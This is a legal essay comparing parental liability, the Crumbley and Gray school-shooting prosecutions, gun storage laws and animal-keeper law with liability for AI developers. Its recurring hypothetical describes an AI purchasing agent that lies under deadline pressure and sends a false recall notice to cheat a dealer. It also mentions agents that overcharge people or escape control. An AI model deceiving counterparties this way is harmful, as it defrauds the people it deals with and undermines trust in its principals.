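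A presumption of fault for AI developers, like the Dutch one for parents of 14- and 15-year-olds, would be easier to defend than these ordinances because it would apply only to claims for damages and would not punish anyone. It would also rest on better evidence, since a model's repeated lies show a good deal about how its developer trained and tested it, while friends, temperament and neighborhood matter too much for a teenager's second offense to reveal more than a little about the parents.

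### Comparisons of youth crime

OJJDP describes only one comparison across states, made in 1963 by the federal Department of Health, Education and Welfare. The department found slightly more juvenile delinquency in 16 states with civil statutes than in the country as a whole. This is weak evidence of the statutes' effect. States with a bad delinquency problem may have been the most likely to pass them, and without figures from before and after, nobody can tell whether delinquency would have been worse otherwise.

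Paul Alexander, a judge in Toledo, Ohio, followed more than 1,000 prosecutions for contributing to delinquency between 1937 and 1946, about half of them against parents. Three quarters of those parents pleaded guilty or lost at trial, and a quarter of that group went to prison. Some became better parents, but arrests of parents kept rising, and Alexander found "no evidence that punishing parents has any effect whatsoever" on delinquency. He had no similar city without prosecutions to compare with Toledo, and the Second World War took many fathers away and put many mothers to work during those years.

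The most favorable figure comes from Silverton, Oregon, a town of 6,400 people. A 1995 ordinance there let the town charge parents with "failing to supervise a minor" whenever their child broke the municipal code. The mayor reported that juvenile crime had fallen by 44.5%, but the ordinance had been in force only a short time, and the mayor was not a neutral judge of it. In a town that small, a few frequent offenders moving away or growing up could produce a large drop. Youth crime was also falling nationally. According to the University of Florida, juvenile homicides fell by 58% in the decade after 1994.

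Geis and Binder (1991), in *Sins of Their Children*, examined New Hampshire statistics and federal data and concluded that parental liability laws do not significantly affect delinquency. They acknowledged that definitive data did not exist, and argued that legislators and judges should therefore stop punishing parents.

In a later review, Brank and Scott found no systematic test of whether the laws reduce juvenile crime. They proposed an experiment in Jacksonville, Florida, where parents of children who break curfew can face a $100 fine but may take a parenting class or do community service instead. Judges could randomly assign parents to one of the three or to no sanction, and researchers could compare how often the children got into trouble again. Colleen Sbeglia, a developmental psychologist, led a 2024 review for the *Annual Review of Criminology* with Randolph, Cavanagh and Cauffman.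 She told Knowable Magazine that the team had planned to survey research on the effects of these sanctions and then realized, "Oh, we don't have much to write about." County records rarely show how often anyone takes action against parents, and definitions of offenses such as truancy vary by place.

### What rare enforcement does to the evidence

*An Empirical Study of Parental Responsibility Laws* (Harris, 2006) reports on a survey of every police chief and prosecutor in Oregon. Silverton's parental responsibility ordinance had been famous in the state for a decade, and *Law Would Spank Parents* (Kreller, 1995) reported that legislators had passed a softer statewide version. But the replies to Harris's survey showed "overwhelmingly" that officials in most places rarely or never enforced such laws, according to the Peoria Chronicle's *Parental responsibility laws largely unenforced, likely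 unconstitutional*. Harris thought the laws mainly expressed a community's values about parenting, though they did make strict enforcement of curfews more likely.

Other officials have given similar accounts. Brank, Hoetger and colleagues (2014), in *Using Mail Surveys to Assess Perceptions of Law Enforcement Officers*, found that police chiefs and prosecutors generally did not think the laws were effective, even though they tended to blame parents for delinquency. These are opinions, not measurements of crime, but officials who doubt a law are unlikely to use it much. In Maryland, the president of the state prosecutors' association told The Baltimore Banner that charges of contributing to delinquency were rare, and he could recall at least four cases in his own county.

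With so little enforcement, even a successful law's effect would be hard to detect. If a county with 1,000 youth offenses a year punished ten parents, and each punishment prevented one offense, the total would fall by 1%. Chance alone would often move it by about 3% in either direction. The effect would be larger if other parents heard about the cases and became stricter, but nobody knows how many do.

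Nobody has shown whether these laws reduce youth crime. A critic who says that liability for another's choices doesn't deter goes as far beyond the evidence as the mayor of Silverton did.

### Why parents may not respond, and whether developers would

A parent in Idaho risks at most $2,500 under the civil statute. If one victim in 20 sued, the expected cost to the parent of a serious act of vandalism would be $125, which is little reason to change how one raises a child. Developers would face this problem only if legislators capped their liability too. A cap of $25,000 would leave the laptop dealer bearing half of the loss.

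Weak enforcement could be a problem with developers as well. A dealer who has lost $50,000 has good reason to sue and doesn't need a prosecutor. But if an AI agent overcharges 10,000 people by $40 each, most of them will never notice, and the rest will find a lawsuit too expensive unless they can sue together.

Many parents cannot pay, and many know little about the law. Michigan State University describes a study of 324 boys aged 13 to 17 that linked re-offending to their mothers' poor knowledge of the juvenile justice system. However, knowing the system is different from knowing one's own liability, and the mothers' ignorance may not have caused the offenses. Neither problem applies to a large AI company, which has money and lawyers. A three-person start-up may have no more to lose than a poor family and would be nearly judgment-proof.

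Parents' influence over teenagers is also limited. Brank and Scott compare these laws to a university that docks professors' pay when their students fail. Teaching affects learning, but punishing the teacher for every failure would still be irrational. The comparison is less convincing for developers, who have much more control over how their models turn out. Developers still cannot remove every bad tendency, even under threat of damages, but the threat may persuade them to test for longer or delay a release.

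Parents and developers also differ in motive. Most parents already want badly to keep their children out of trouble, so a fine adds little incentive. A developer whose agent cheats a stranger may otherwise lose nothing, and its customer may even be pleased with the price. Liability therefore adds more to a developer's incentives than to a parent's. Even if a good experiment found that fining parents has no effect on youth crime, it would be weak evidence that damages have no effect on AI companies.

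### Poor families and single mothers

Critics object that these laws are hardest on parents who are already struggling. Sbeglia gave Knowable Magazine the example of a poor single mother who has several children and more than one job. If her son skips school and she has to pay several hundred dollars, she may take extra shifts and have even less time to watch him. Quarreling over the money may also damage their relationship, and a warm relationship with a mother seems to protect boys against re-offending. The law could therefore cause some of the crime it was supposed to prevent, although researchers have not tested this.

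In Orange County, California, police arrested a single mother in front of television cameras because her child had missed more than a tenth of the school year. The child had sickle cell anemia and had been at medical appointments. *Show me a bad kid and I'll show you a lousy parent* (Hutchinson, Parada and Smandych, 2009) collects criticism of penalizing parents from Australia, Canada and Britain. It cites two Australian writers, Bessant and Hil, who asked whether a state that penalizes parents would accept the same liability for crimes by young people in its own care.

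This is a strong objection to fining parents, but it mostly doesn't apply to AI companies. Small developers might complain that they can afford lawyers and insurance less easily than large ones, but legislators could address that by adjusting the rules to a company's size, regardless of how autonomous its product is.

### Public opinion and the laws of 2025 and 2026

In a 1954 Gallup poll, 86% of Americans agreed that parents should pay for property damage by their children. Support for harsher measures is weaker. *Paying for the Crimes of Their Children* (Brank and Weisz, 2004) used a national telephone survey of 988 adults from November 1999. Asked who was most responsible for a teenager's crime besides the teenager, 69% chose parents, 22% peers, 9% the media and fewer than 1% schools. But relatively few agreed that parents were to blame or should be punished.

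People also hold parents less responsible as children get older. *The sins of the child* (Aizpurua, Applegate and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier experiments in which Americans held the parents of 9- and 10-year-olds more responsible than the parents of teenagers, and held older children more responsible than younger ones. One experiment found no difference between the parents of 13-year-olds and those of 17-year-olds, so the decline may not be steady. The paper's own survey of 662 students at two southeastern universities found little support for punishing parents and a lot for training them. The age results fit the intuition behind the autonomy defense, except that participants in these experiments could assign the responsibility to an older child.

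Legislators have nonetheless become stricter recently. *Parents across US are being held responsible for kids' crimes* (Seattle's Child) describes a Louisiana law, in force since mid-2026, that lets courts fine parents up to $5,000 if a child aged 14 or older is convicted of making a school threat. Louisiana could already prosecute parents, and imprison them for up to ten years, if a child under 17 took part in a violent felony. In the Netherlands, by contrast, parents' liability weakens when a child turns 14.

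A New Jersey law that took effect in 2026 makes parents liable when their child incites a public brawl that damages property. Parents can face six months in jail in the most serious cases. In June 2026, Covington, Georgia, adopted fines of up to $2,000, or 30 days in jail, for parents whose children shoplift, vandalize property or break curfew. Detroit promised stricter curfew enforcement in July 2025, and Cavanagh (2025) warned in *Detroit Parents Face Fines If Their Children Break Curfew* that fining parents there could do more harm than good. The sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina, has charged 12 parents in connection with their children's crimes since January 2025. Brank told a reporter that it is not known whether laws like these reduce youth crime.

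At least 13 states, including Connecticut, Florida, Utah and Montana, have passed laws to protect parents from accusations of neglect when they let children do reasonable things alone. A developer that gave an agent more freedom after careful testing might ask for similar protection, but these laws concern neglect, and the same states also have civil liability statutes. Parents who reasonably let a 12-year-old walk to the park can still have to pay for a window he breaks there on purpose.

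## Parents convicted after school shootings: Crumbley and Gray

Most parental liability laws only make parents pay damages or a fine. But in 2024 and 2026, American juries convicted three parents of manslaughter or murder after their teenage sons carried out school shootings. Both boys planned to kill, and both received life sentences. Their parents were still convicted, so another person's deliberate choice is not enough by itself to release a defendant from liability.

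### What James and Jennifer Crumbley knew

On November 30, 2021, 15-year-old Ethan Crumbley shot and killed four students at Oxford High School in Michigan and wounded six other students and a teacher. *People of the State of Michigan v James Robert Crumbley* (Murray, 2023), the appeal ruling that let the case against Ethan's parents go to trial, describes the prosecution's evidence about the months before the shooting.

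In March 2021, Ethan texted his mother, Jennifer, that someone was in the house, and later that a demon was throwing bowls in the kitchen. She often didn't reply. He told a friend that when he asked for a doctor, his father, James, gave him pills and told him to "suck it up", and that his mother laughed. By November his best friend had moved away, and his dog and a grandparent had died.

On November 26, James bought a nine-millimeter handgun. Jennifer took Ethan to a shooting range the next day and described the gun on Instagram as his Christmas present. On November 29, a teacher saw Ethan looking at ammunition on his phone, and the school left Jennifer a message. She texted her son that she wasn't mad: "You have to learn not to get caught."

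The next morning, another teacher saw Ethan's math worksheet, on which he had drawn a gun much like the new one and a body bleeding from bullet holes. He had also written "Blood everywhere" and "Help me". The school counselor, Shawn Hopkins, called the parents in and urged them to get Ethan medical help that day. Jennifer said they had to go back to work, and James didn't disagree. They did not mention the gun, and nobody looked in Ethan's backpack, where he was carrying it. He started shooting about two hours after his parents left. Police later found the gun locks in the house still in their packaging. The parents' safe, which held two other guns, had the combination 000.

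Separate juries convicted each of Ethan Crumbley's parents of four counts of involuntary manslaughter in early 2024, and a judge sentenced both to 10 to 15 years in prison. Berg reports in *Michigan Court of Appeals won't hear Oxford shooter's parents' appeals separately* that no American parent had previously been convicted of manslaughter over a child's mass shooting. The Crumbleys maintain that they knew nothing of Ethan's plans and never noticed his mental state getting worse.

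### Why Ethan's choice did not break the causal link

Prosecutors accused the parents of gross negligence, either for storing the gun and ammunition where Ethan could get them or for failing to take reasonable care to control him. The second accusation closely follows the supervision duty in section 316 of the *Restatement*. The parents replied that they had not caused the deaths, because Ethan's intentional killings were a superseding cause.

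In March 2023, three judges of the Michigan Court of Appeals rejected this argument. Their reasoning, in Murray's opinion, went as follows:

1. The parents' conduct was a factual cause of the deaths. A jury could find that Ethan would not have killed anyone that day if they hadn't bought him a gun, left it unsecured and refused to take him out of school.
2. A death can have several legal causes. The parents' conduct only had to be a substantial factor in it, so Ethan's guilt did not settle theirs.
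3. A later act cuts the causal link only if it was not reasonably foreseeable. Earlier Michigan decisions had said that a third party's intentional misconduct generally does cut the link, and the parents read this as a fixed rule. But the earlier decisions gave a reason, which was that people usually can't foresee such misconduct. Where they can, the reason no longer applies.
4. A jury could find that these parents should have foreseen a shooting. They knew about the hallucinations, the losses, the gun, the ammunition search and the drawing. They did not need to foresee a massacre, only that Ethan would shoot someone that day.

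The third step weakens the autonomy defense the most. The judges treated the boy's free choice only as a reason why the parents might not have expected the killings, and evidence of what the parents knew could outweigh it.

Murray also doubted that Ethan's act was the sort of independent event that can break a causal link. In an 1878 Michigan case, a man knocked another man down, and a horse unconnected to the attacker then kicked or jumped on the victim and killed him. The Crumbleys had armed their son, left his mental illness untreated and kept him in the place where he went on to kill. A developer's connection to the behavior of a model it trained is at least as close as theirs was to Ethan's act.

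The ruling is narrow, however. The judges decided only whether there was enough evidence for a trial, and they limited their decision to what they called unique facts. Judge Riordan (2023) added in a concurring opinion that poor parenting is not a crime, and that the parents might well have won their appeal without evidence as specific as the drawing. The Michigan Supreme Court (2023) declined to review the decision.

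The same court, the Michigan Court of Appeals, reached the opposite result in *People v Aiyash* (2024). A gas station clerk had locked the door on a suspected thief, who then shot and killed another customer. Unlike the Crumbleys, the clerk had not given the shooter a gun. The judges held that the clerk could not reasonably have foreseen the shooting, so it broke the causal link between his locking the door and the death, and he could not be guilty of manslaughter.

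An argument much like the autonomy defense did succeed for staff at Ethan's school. Victims' families sued them, but in September 2024 the Court of Appeals held that the staff had governmental immunity. The judges stressed that Ethan had "made the definite and premeditated decision" to bring the gun, according to Michigan Public (2024). Under Michigan's immunity statute, public employees are liable only if their gross negligence was the single most immediate and direct cause of the harm. A shooter will nearly always be a more direct cause than someone who failed to stop him. Legislators who wanted to give AI developers an autonomy defense could use the same wording, and developers would then almost always escape liability when an agent acted on its own.

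### The Crumbleys' appeals

Both Crumbley parents are still contesting their convictions. In June 2025, Judge Cheryl Matthews found that prosecutors had failed to disclose agreements with two important witnesses, but she refused to order new trials because she thought that would be too severe, the Associated Press (2025) reported. A month later, the state Supreme Court declined to release Jennifer on bond, according to Michigan Public's *MI Supreme Court denies Jennifer Crumbley release request* (2025). The Court of Appeals will hear both appeals together and appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

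In her brief, Jennifer argues that she had no legal duty to prevent her son's intentional crimes and knew of no "specific dangerous tendencies", as CBS News reported in *Jennifer Crumbley asks appeals court to throw out her involuntary manslaughter convictions*. She also objects that prosecutors charged Ethan as an adult while charging her with failing to control a minor. This objection has some force, because if a boy is mature enough to bear full responsibility for murder, it seems odd to treat him as a child whom his mother should have restrained. But a 15-year-old can understand that murder is wrong while still living under his parents' authority, in a house where they decide who can reach the guns.

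### Colin Gray and the Georgia murder charge

On September 4, 2024, 14-year-old Colt Gray killed two students and two teachers at Apalachee High School in Georgia with a rifle his father had given him for Christmas. In March 2026, a jury took less than two hours to convict the father, Colin Gray, on 27 counts, including second-degree murder, involuntary manslaughter, cruelty to children and reckless conduct. 6abc's *Father sentenced to 15 years in prison in Georgia high school shooting* (2026) reports that months before Gray bought the rifle, law enforcement officers had asked him to restrict his son's access to guns. Gray also knew that Colt kept a shrine on his bedroom wall to the gunman in the 2018 high school shooting in Parkland, Florida.

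Gray testified that the present came with rules: Colt could fire the rifle at the range, and it would become his at 18 if he did well at school. Gray's lawyer argued that Gray had misjudged the warning signs and that Colt had hidden his plans.

Georgia's prosecutors used a different legal theory from Michigan's. WHDH's *Colin Gray, who gave his son the gun* (2026) explains that second-degree murder in Georgia means causing a child's death by committing the crime of cruelty to children. Criminal negligence is enough for the less serious form of that crime, and the child who suffers need not be the defendant's own. The jury could therefore convict Gray of second-degree murder for the deaths of the two students, both 14, but only of involuntary manslaughter for those of the two teachers. The prosecutors did not have to prove that he had failed in a duty to control Colt. They focused on his decision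 to give the boy a rifle and let him keep it.

On July 30, 2026, Judge Nicholas Primm sentenced Gray to 15 years. Prosecutors had asked for 80 and the defense for 10. A longer version of the same news report, published by Hits FM, quotes Primm telling Gray that Gray had not intended the crimes, and that the court had to distinguish his acts from Colt's "malignant heart". Two days earlier, Primm had given Colt life without parole. Ethan Crumbley received the same sentence, but judges must now review it, according to CBS News' *Michigan Supreme Court orders new review*.

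The sons' choices did matter, since the parents received far shorter sentences than the boys who fired the guns. This fits the intuition that a person who decides to do harm deserves more blame than one who carelessly makes it possible. But the parents still shared the blame, even though their sons were fully guilty.

### Negligent entrustment

Under section 390 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who supplies a thing to another person is liable for negligent entrustment if they know or have reason to know that the recipient is likely to use it in an unreasonably dangerous way because of youth, inexperience or some other reason. This is a civil claim, so Gray was not charged with it, but it describes his conduct better than negligent supervision does.

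Negligent supervision depends on the defendant's relationship to the person who caused the harm, whereas in negligent entrustment the fault lies in supplying the thing used to cause it. The supplier may be a stranger with no power over what happens next, and the recipient may be an adult. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a store sold a rifle to a very drunk man, who used it to shoot his former girlfriend and left her quadriplegic. The Florida Supreme Court held that she could sue the store.

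A developer that has lost control of its system can compare itself to the California father who could not control his adult son. This is one of the developer's better arguments, but it only helps against a claim of negligent supervision, not a claim that the developer should never have handed the system over.

The idea could apply to the laptop case in two ways. The developer may have entrusted an agent prone to lying to a hotel group that was unlikely to check its messages. Or the hotel group may have entrusted an email account and a budget to an agent it had reason to distrust. The second version stretches the doctrine, because the recipient is normally a person, but a court could treat the same facts as ordinary negligence.

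Developers who want protection can also point to a precedent in gun law. In 2005, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which blocks most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products. Congress decided that these companies should owe less because someone else chose to do the harm, but it kept an exception for sellers who negligently entrust a gun to someone they should know is dangerous. Also, unlike an AI agent, a gun dealer's customer is a person whom the state can imprison and the victim can sue.

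### Warnings, capability and a cheap precaution

The parents in both cases had specific warnings, gave their sons the weapons they used and skipped an easy precaution. The Crumbleys had seen the drawing, and officers had spoken to Gray about guns. The Crumbleys' gun came with two locks, and Primm told Gray that if he had used gun locks or removed the ammunition from the house, "you wouldn't be here today."

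The Alaska parents who won their case in 1999 had only general warnings, had not supplied the gun and had no such easy precaution available. With so few cases, it is hard to tell how much each of the three elements mattered. Riordan considered the drawing essential, but Georgia's prosecutors relied on warnings spread over a long period, so a jury may not always need such an immediate sign.

The laptop dealer could try to prove the same three things. Suppose the developer's tests had shown the purchasing agent inventing safety notices, the developer had still let it write to anyone, and a simple filter could have held any recall message until a person approved it. The developer's claim that the agent chose to lie would be no more persuasive than Gray's claim that Colt concealed his intent. If the tests had not shown this, or no practical filter existed, the developer would have a much better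 defense.

### Do gun storage laws save lives?

Child-access prevention laws penalize adults who carelessly store guns where children can get them. Michigan's took effect in February 2024, more than two years after the Oxford shooting, and Georgia had none that covered careless storage when Colt Gray attacked his school.

Child-access prevention laws have much better evidence behind them than parental liability statutes. The 2024 edition of *The Science of Gun Policy*, a review by the research institute RAND, gives its highest rating, "supportive", to the evidence that these laws reduce firearm suicides, accidental shootings and firearm homicides among young people. That rating requires at least three reasonably sound studies that find effects in the same direction and draw on at least two independent data sets. RAND found the evidence on mass shootings inconclusive, which is unsurprising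 because they are so rare.

One of the stronger studies, *Child access prevention laws and juvenile firearm-related homicides* (Anderson, Sabia and Tekin, 2021), examines deliberate harm to other people. It used FBI homicide reports from 1985 to 2013 to compare states that adopted the laws at different times with states that did not. Gun homicides by juveniles fell by about 17% where the laws were in force, and the states with the strictest storage standard accounted for most of the fall. The study found no such change in gun homicides by adults or in killings by juveniles without guns, which should also have fallen if violence had simply been declining in those states. The FBI data have gaps because police often don't know the age of a killer they haven't caught, but the gaps would distort the result only if they changed when the laws did.

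Azad and colleagues (*JAMA Pediatrics*, 2020) compared two kinds of gun law using deaths of children under 15 between 1991 and 2016. Laws that punished adults for negligent gun storage were associated with a 13% lower rate of gun deaths. Laws that applied only to reckless conduct, such as knowingly giving a child a gun, showed no clear effect.

Locking up a gun is a specific, inexpensive duty within a parent's control, unlike controlling a teenager. A parent who wants to obey a storage law knows exactly what to do, and the lock works even if the parent has misjudged the child. These features probably explain much of the difference in results. Some of the difference also arises because researchers can measure the effect of storage laws more easily, since states adopted them at different times and gun deaths are well recorded.

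It is less clear that fear of punishment produces the effect. Cox and Rich reported in *The Washington Post* in 2018 that children had committed at least 145 school shootings since 1999. The Post could trace the gun in 105 of them, and in 80% of those it came from the child's home or from relatives or friends. Only four adults had been convicted for failing to lock up the guns. Perhaps the laws work mostly because gun owners learn from them what is expected, with doctors and gun shops passing the message on.

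For AI, this is a reason to add specific duties to general liability. Legislators could require companies to have a human approve large payments, for example, or to give an agent access only to the accounts it needs. Such rules would work even if a developer misjudged its agent's character. But they would go out of date quickly, and nobody can list every dangerous thing an agent might do, so victims would still need a general negligence claim for harms the rules don't cover.

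### Novelty, selective charges and hindsight

Critics of the Crumbley prosecution said that it invented a crime after the fact. Mike Nichols of the Criminal Defense Attorneys of Michigan called it a "novel theory" in an interview with Michigan Public (2023), and said that parents had rarely faced such charges unless a statute required it. But involuntary manslaughter is an old crime, and the judges applied an existing test of causation. The criticism is stronger when applied to imprisoning parents before the legislature had required them to lock up their guns. A storage law gives parents fair notice, and a similar rule for AI would give developers the same notice.

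Prosecutors also charge people selectively. Hopkins had seen the drawing too and let Ethan go back to class, but prosecutors did not charge him. Riordan defended this decision, arguing that Hopkins did not know about the new gun and so had much less reason than the parents to expect a shooting. That is a good reason not to charge Hopkins, but it doesn't explain why so few adults whose guns children took to school ever faced charges.

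Outcomes also vary for reasons that have little to do with what the parent could have prevented. In Illinois, the father of the man who attacked a Fourth of July parade in 2022 pleaded guilty to misdemeanors and got 60 days in jail. In Michigan, a judge dismissed a manslaughter case against the mother of a teenage driver whose crash killed an 18-year-old, and the victim's mother is appealing (Maxwell, 2026, *Grosse Pointe mother appeals dismissal of involuntary manslaughter case*). Riordan had warned that if parents are allowed to let a troubled teenager drive, they should not automatically be criminals when the teenager does harm with the car. Civil claims avoid some of this variation because they don't require a prosecutor.

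The hindsight objection is harder to answer. Many teenagers are lonely, grieving or mentally ill and live in houses with guns, and almost none of them shoot anyone at school. Once jurors know that one did, earlier signs look like warnings. In an experiment, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) gave two groups the same information about a city's flood risk. In the group asked whether the city should pay for a precaution, 24% said yes. In the group told that a flood had happened, 57% said the city should have paid for it.

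Murray's ruling partly guards against this, because it relies on what the parents knew. Every written page of Ethan's journal mentioned plans for a school shooting, but there was no evidence that his parents had read it, and the judges did not count it against them. Jurors may find it harder to disregard such evidence.

A better reply is that a cheap precaution can be worth taking even when the harm is very unlikely. If a lock costs $10 and we value a life at $10 million, the lock is worth using whenever it lowers the chance of a death by more than one in a million. The risk that a distressed boy would shoot himself was surely higher than that, so the Crumbleys had good reason to lock up the gun even if they had never considered a school shooting. This arithmetic shows that they were careless, but not that they were careless enough to deserve ten years in prison, and the critics have a stronger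 case on that question.

Developers mostly face claims for damages, so if hindsight biased a jury against them, they would usually have to pay money rather than go to prison. They also keep dated test results and incident reports, so a court can check what a company knew before the harm far more easily than it can reconstruct what a parent noticed at home.

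## Keepers of animals

The law could hold Ethan Crumbley and Colt Gray responsible for what they did. A horse also acts on its own, but nobody can sue it, so its victims must collect from a person or bear the loss themselves. AI agents are in the same legal position today. The rules on animals are therefore a fairly direct test of whether independence alone should reduce what an owner owes.

In modern law the defendant is usually the keeper, the person who has the animal at their disposal and is responsible for the risk it poses.

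### Paying or handing over the wrongdoer in Roman law

Roman law came closer to an autonomy defense than modern law does. If a slave stole something or damaged property, the victim could bring a noxal action against the owner. An owner who lost the case could pay the damages or hand over the slave. Fathers had the same choice when a child under their legal authority did wrong. The second-century jurist Gaius explained in his *Fourth Commentary* that it would be unjust for a father or master to lose more than the wrongdoer's body because of a son's or slave's misconduct. According to *The Slave as Man (cont.)*, a chapter of W. W. Buckland's 1908 book on Roman slavery, the system grew out of private vengeance, which the two sides could at first avoid by agreeing on a payment.

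The choice capped the owner's loss at the value of the slave. If a slave worth 2,000 sesterces burned down a barn worth 10,000, the owner could hand over the slave, and the barn's owner would bear the other 8,000.

The cap protected only owners who were not at fault themselves. According to the jurists translated in Scott's *The Digest or Pandects* (1932), an owner who knew what the slave was doing had to pay in full and could not hand over the slave instead. The jurist Paul asked about an owner who sees his slave do harm on the far side of a river, and concluded that "knowledge" should count only if the owner could have prevented the act.

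Liability also followed the wrongdoer. Anyone who bought a slave became liable for the slave's earlier wrongs, and a slave who was freed became personally liable. The people handed over suffered for it. *Book IV* of the *Institutes*, the textbook that the emperor Justinian issued in 533, records that Romans had come to find the surrender of children inhumane, though they still allowed it for slaves.

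A parallel action for animals went back to the Twelve Tables, a code of about 450 BC. The owner of a horse that kicked someone could pay or give up the horse. The jurists reasoned that an animal cannot do wrong because it lacks reason, but that its owner was still liable for the damage, up to the same cap. This action covered only harm that came from the animal itself. If a driver had overloaded a mule and the load fell on someone, the victim sued over the driver's carelessness, and no cap applied. In one case a horse sniffed at a mule outside an inn, and the mule kicked and broke the leg of the groom leading the horse. The jurist Alfenus advised that the groom could sue the mule's owner.

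A Roman owner owed less when the animal or slave had acted independently than when the owner was to blame. For some wild animals, the victim could recover nothing under the action. If a bear escaped and hurt someone, for example, the jurists held that its owner had stopped owning it when it escaped. But the magistrates in charge of the streets forbade people to keep dogs, boars, bears or lions near a public road. An owner who disobeyed had to pay whatever a judge thought fair if the animal injured a free person, and double damages for other harm.

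A cap of this kind would work badly for software. A developer that gave the laptop dealer a copy of its purchasing agent would lose almost nothing because, unlike a farmer who gave up an ox, it would still have the original. If the developer had to hand over the model itself, with all rights to it, it would much rather pay the dealer's $50,000, so the cap would matter only in disasters, when victims would need the money most. The Roman claim also ended if the animal died before the case had properly begun, so a developer with the same protection could escape the claim by deleting the agent.

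### Wild animals and known bad habits

The common law has no such cap. It makes keepers of wild animals strictly liable for harm that results from the animals' dangerous nature, however carefully the keepers guard them. Courts judge the danger by the species, not by the individual animal's record. In 1957 the English judge Patrick Devlin held a circus liable after a small dog frightened a trained elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured a woman inside. He did so even though he accepted that the elephant was no more dangerous than a cow. By the same reasoning, a developer could not escape strict liability for a dangerous class of system by showing that its own system had always behaved well.

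The traditional rule for domestic animals is scienter, Latin for "knowingly". A keeper is strictly liable if they knew, or in many places should have known, that the animal had a dangerous tendency. Growling, snapping or baring its teeth may be enough warning, so a dog need not have bitten anyone before, even though people sometimes call this the "one free bite" rule.

Many American states have dropped the knowledge requirement for dogs. Section 3342 of the California Civil Code makes an owner liable when their dog bites someone who is in a public place or lawfully on private property, even if the dog has never shown signs of viciousness. The section covers only bites, so a jogger who breaks her wrist when a friendly Labrador knocks her over has to prove that the owner was negligent or knew the dog tended to jump at people.

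New York took the opposite approach for almost two decades. In *Bard v. Jahnke* (2006), a carpenter was repairing cow mattresses in a dairy barn. Nobody had told him that a breeding bull was loose there, and it charged and slammed him into the pipes of a stall. The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held that he could not sue for negligence. Even if an owner had been careless, a victim could recover only if the owner knew or should have known that the animal had vicious tendencies.

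The same court abandoned this rule in April 2025. Rebecca Flanders, a postal carrier, was delivering a package when a 70-pound dog slipped past its owner, Stephen Goodfellow, and bit her shoulder. She needed several operations. Goodfellow said he had never seen the dog growl or bare its teeth. Two other postal workers swore that it used to snarl, slam into the windows and bite at the glass when they came to the door, and that anyone at home would have noticed. Writing for a unanimous court in *Flanders v. Goodfellow*, Halligan (2025) held that a jury could find the owners should have known the dog was dangerous. She also restored Flanders's negligence claim. Victims in New York can now argue that the owner knew or should have known the animal was dangerous, that the owner was careless, or both. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the Goodfellows had to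 pay.

Halligan's main criticism of the old rule was that owners have little reason to find out what their animals are like if they are liable only for tendencies they knew or should have known about. A developer under the same rule would have a reason to skip the simulated bargaining that might reveal an agent's habit of lying. The old rule had also become hard to apply because judges kept making exceptions, for a cow that wandered onto a road and for veterinary clinics. And it had left a person without a claim after a dog dragged a metal bicycle rack into a busy street and the rack hit them.

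### The horse on the Devon road

England and Wales replaced their common-law rules with the *Animals Act 1971*. Under section 2(1), the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species is strictly liable for any damage it causes. The *Animals Act 1971* defines a dangerous species, in section 6, as one that people in the British Islands do not commonly domesticate and whose adults are likely to do severe damage. For every other animal, section 2(2) makes the keeper strictly liable if the victim can show three things:

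1. The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal did cause it.
2. That likelihood came from characteristics that animals of the species do not normally have, or do not normally have "except at particular times or in particular circumstances".
3. The keeper knew of those characteristics.

The phrase about particular circumstances decided the best-known case under the Act, *Mirvahedy v Henley* (Nicholls, 2003). Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home from work in Devon one night in August 1996. Something unknown had terrified three horses belonging to the Henleys, and they had broken out of their field and run about a mile to a main road. One of them collided with Mirvahedy's car and badly injured him. As Lady Justice Hale recorded in the appeal, the trial judge found that the Henleys had not been negligent, and Mirvahedy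 did not challenge that finding, so he could win only under section 2(2).

Mirvahedy could easily show that a loose horse on a fast road is likely to do severe damage, and the Henleys knew that frightened horses bolt. The dispute was over the second requirement. *Bodey v Hall* sets out the two ways judges had read it in earlier cases. The Henleys argued that any horse may bolt in terror, so their horses had no abnormal characteristic. Mirvahedy argued that horses do not normally crash through fences except in particular circumstances, such as extreme fright, and that the statute covered such behaviour.

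The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed with Mirvahedy by three votes to two. Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses* reported that the keepers were liable even though they had fenced the horses in adequately. The decision still leaves some harm outside strict liability. The case summary *Mirvahedy v Henley and another* reproduces Nicholls's example of a cow that stumbles and falls on someone. The injury may well be severe, but only because cows are always heavy, so the keeper would be liable only if negligent.

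The two judges in the minority reasonably worried that the majority's reading lets in much that the second requirement seems designed to keep out, since almost any normal behavior happens in some particular circumstance. The problem comes partly from the Act's wording. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2001) quotes a simpler 1967 draft by the Law Commission, the official body that proposes law reforms. The draft would have made keepers liable for known dangerous characteristics, whether or not they were normal for the species. Mulheron's *Liability for Animals* (2016) reports that the government consulted on changing the Act in 2009 and that two bills were also proposed, without result.

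Strict liability also raises a question of fairness to careful keepers. *The House of Lords and the Animals Act* (2003), a note in the Cambridge Law Journal, suggests that one might expect strict liability where keepers are much better placed than victims to control the risk, as with exotic animals that the public knows little about. Horses are not exotic, but a driver who meets one in the dark can do very little, while its keeper chooses the field and the fence and can buy insurance.

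An AI agent may also behave differently under pressure. Suppose the purchasing agent is honest in ordinary bargaining but tends to invent facts when a deadline is near and it has not reached its target price. If the hotel group knew this and Parliament had extended section 2(2) to software, the group would be liable for the false recall notice without proof of carelessness. Showing that most agents of this type invent facts in the same circumstances would be no defence.

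The Act also reverses the Roman rule about the escaped bear. Under section 6, a keeper who loses an animal remains its keeper until someone else becomes one. Under a similar rule for AI, the last company to control a runaway agent would remain liable for it, which would give companies a strong reason not to lose control.

### Why German farmers pay less than pet owners

When the German Civil Code came into force in 1900, section 833 made keepers strictly liable for harm by any animal. Farmers' organizations objected that this was a heavy burden on people who could not make a living without animals, and in 1908 the Reichstag added an exception for domestic animals that serve the keeper's occupation, business or livelihood. Keepers of these animals are not liable if they prove that they supervised the animal with reasonable care, or that the damage would have happened anyway. A shepherd whose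 sheepdog bites a visitor can therefore avoid paying by proving care, but a family with a pet dog must pay for a bite however careful they were.

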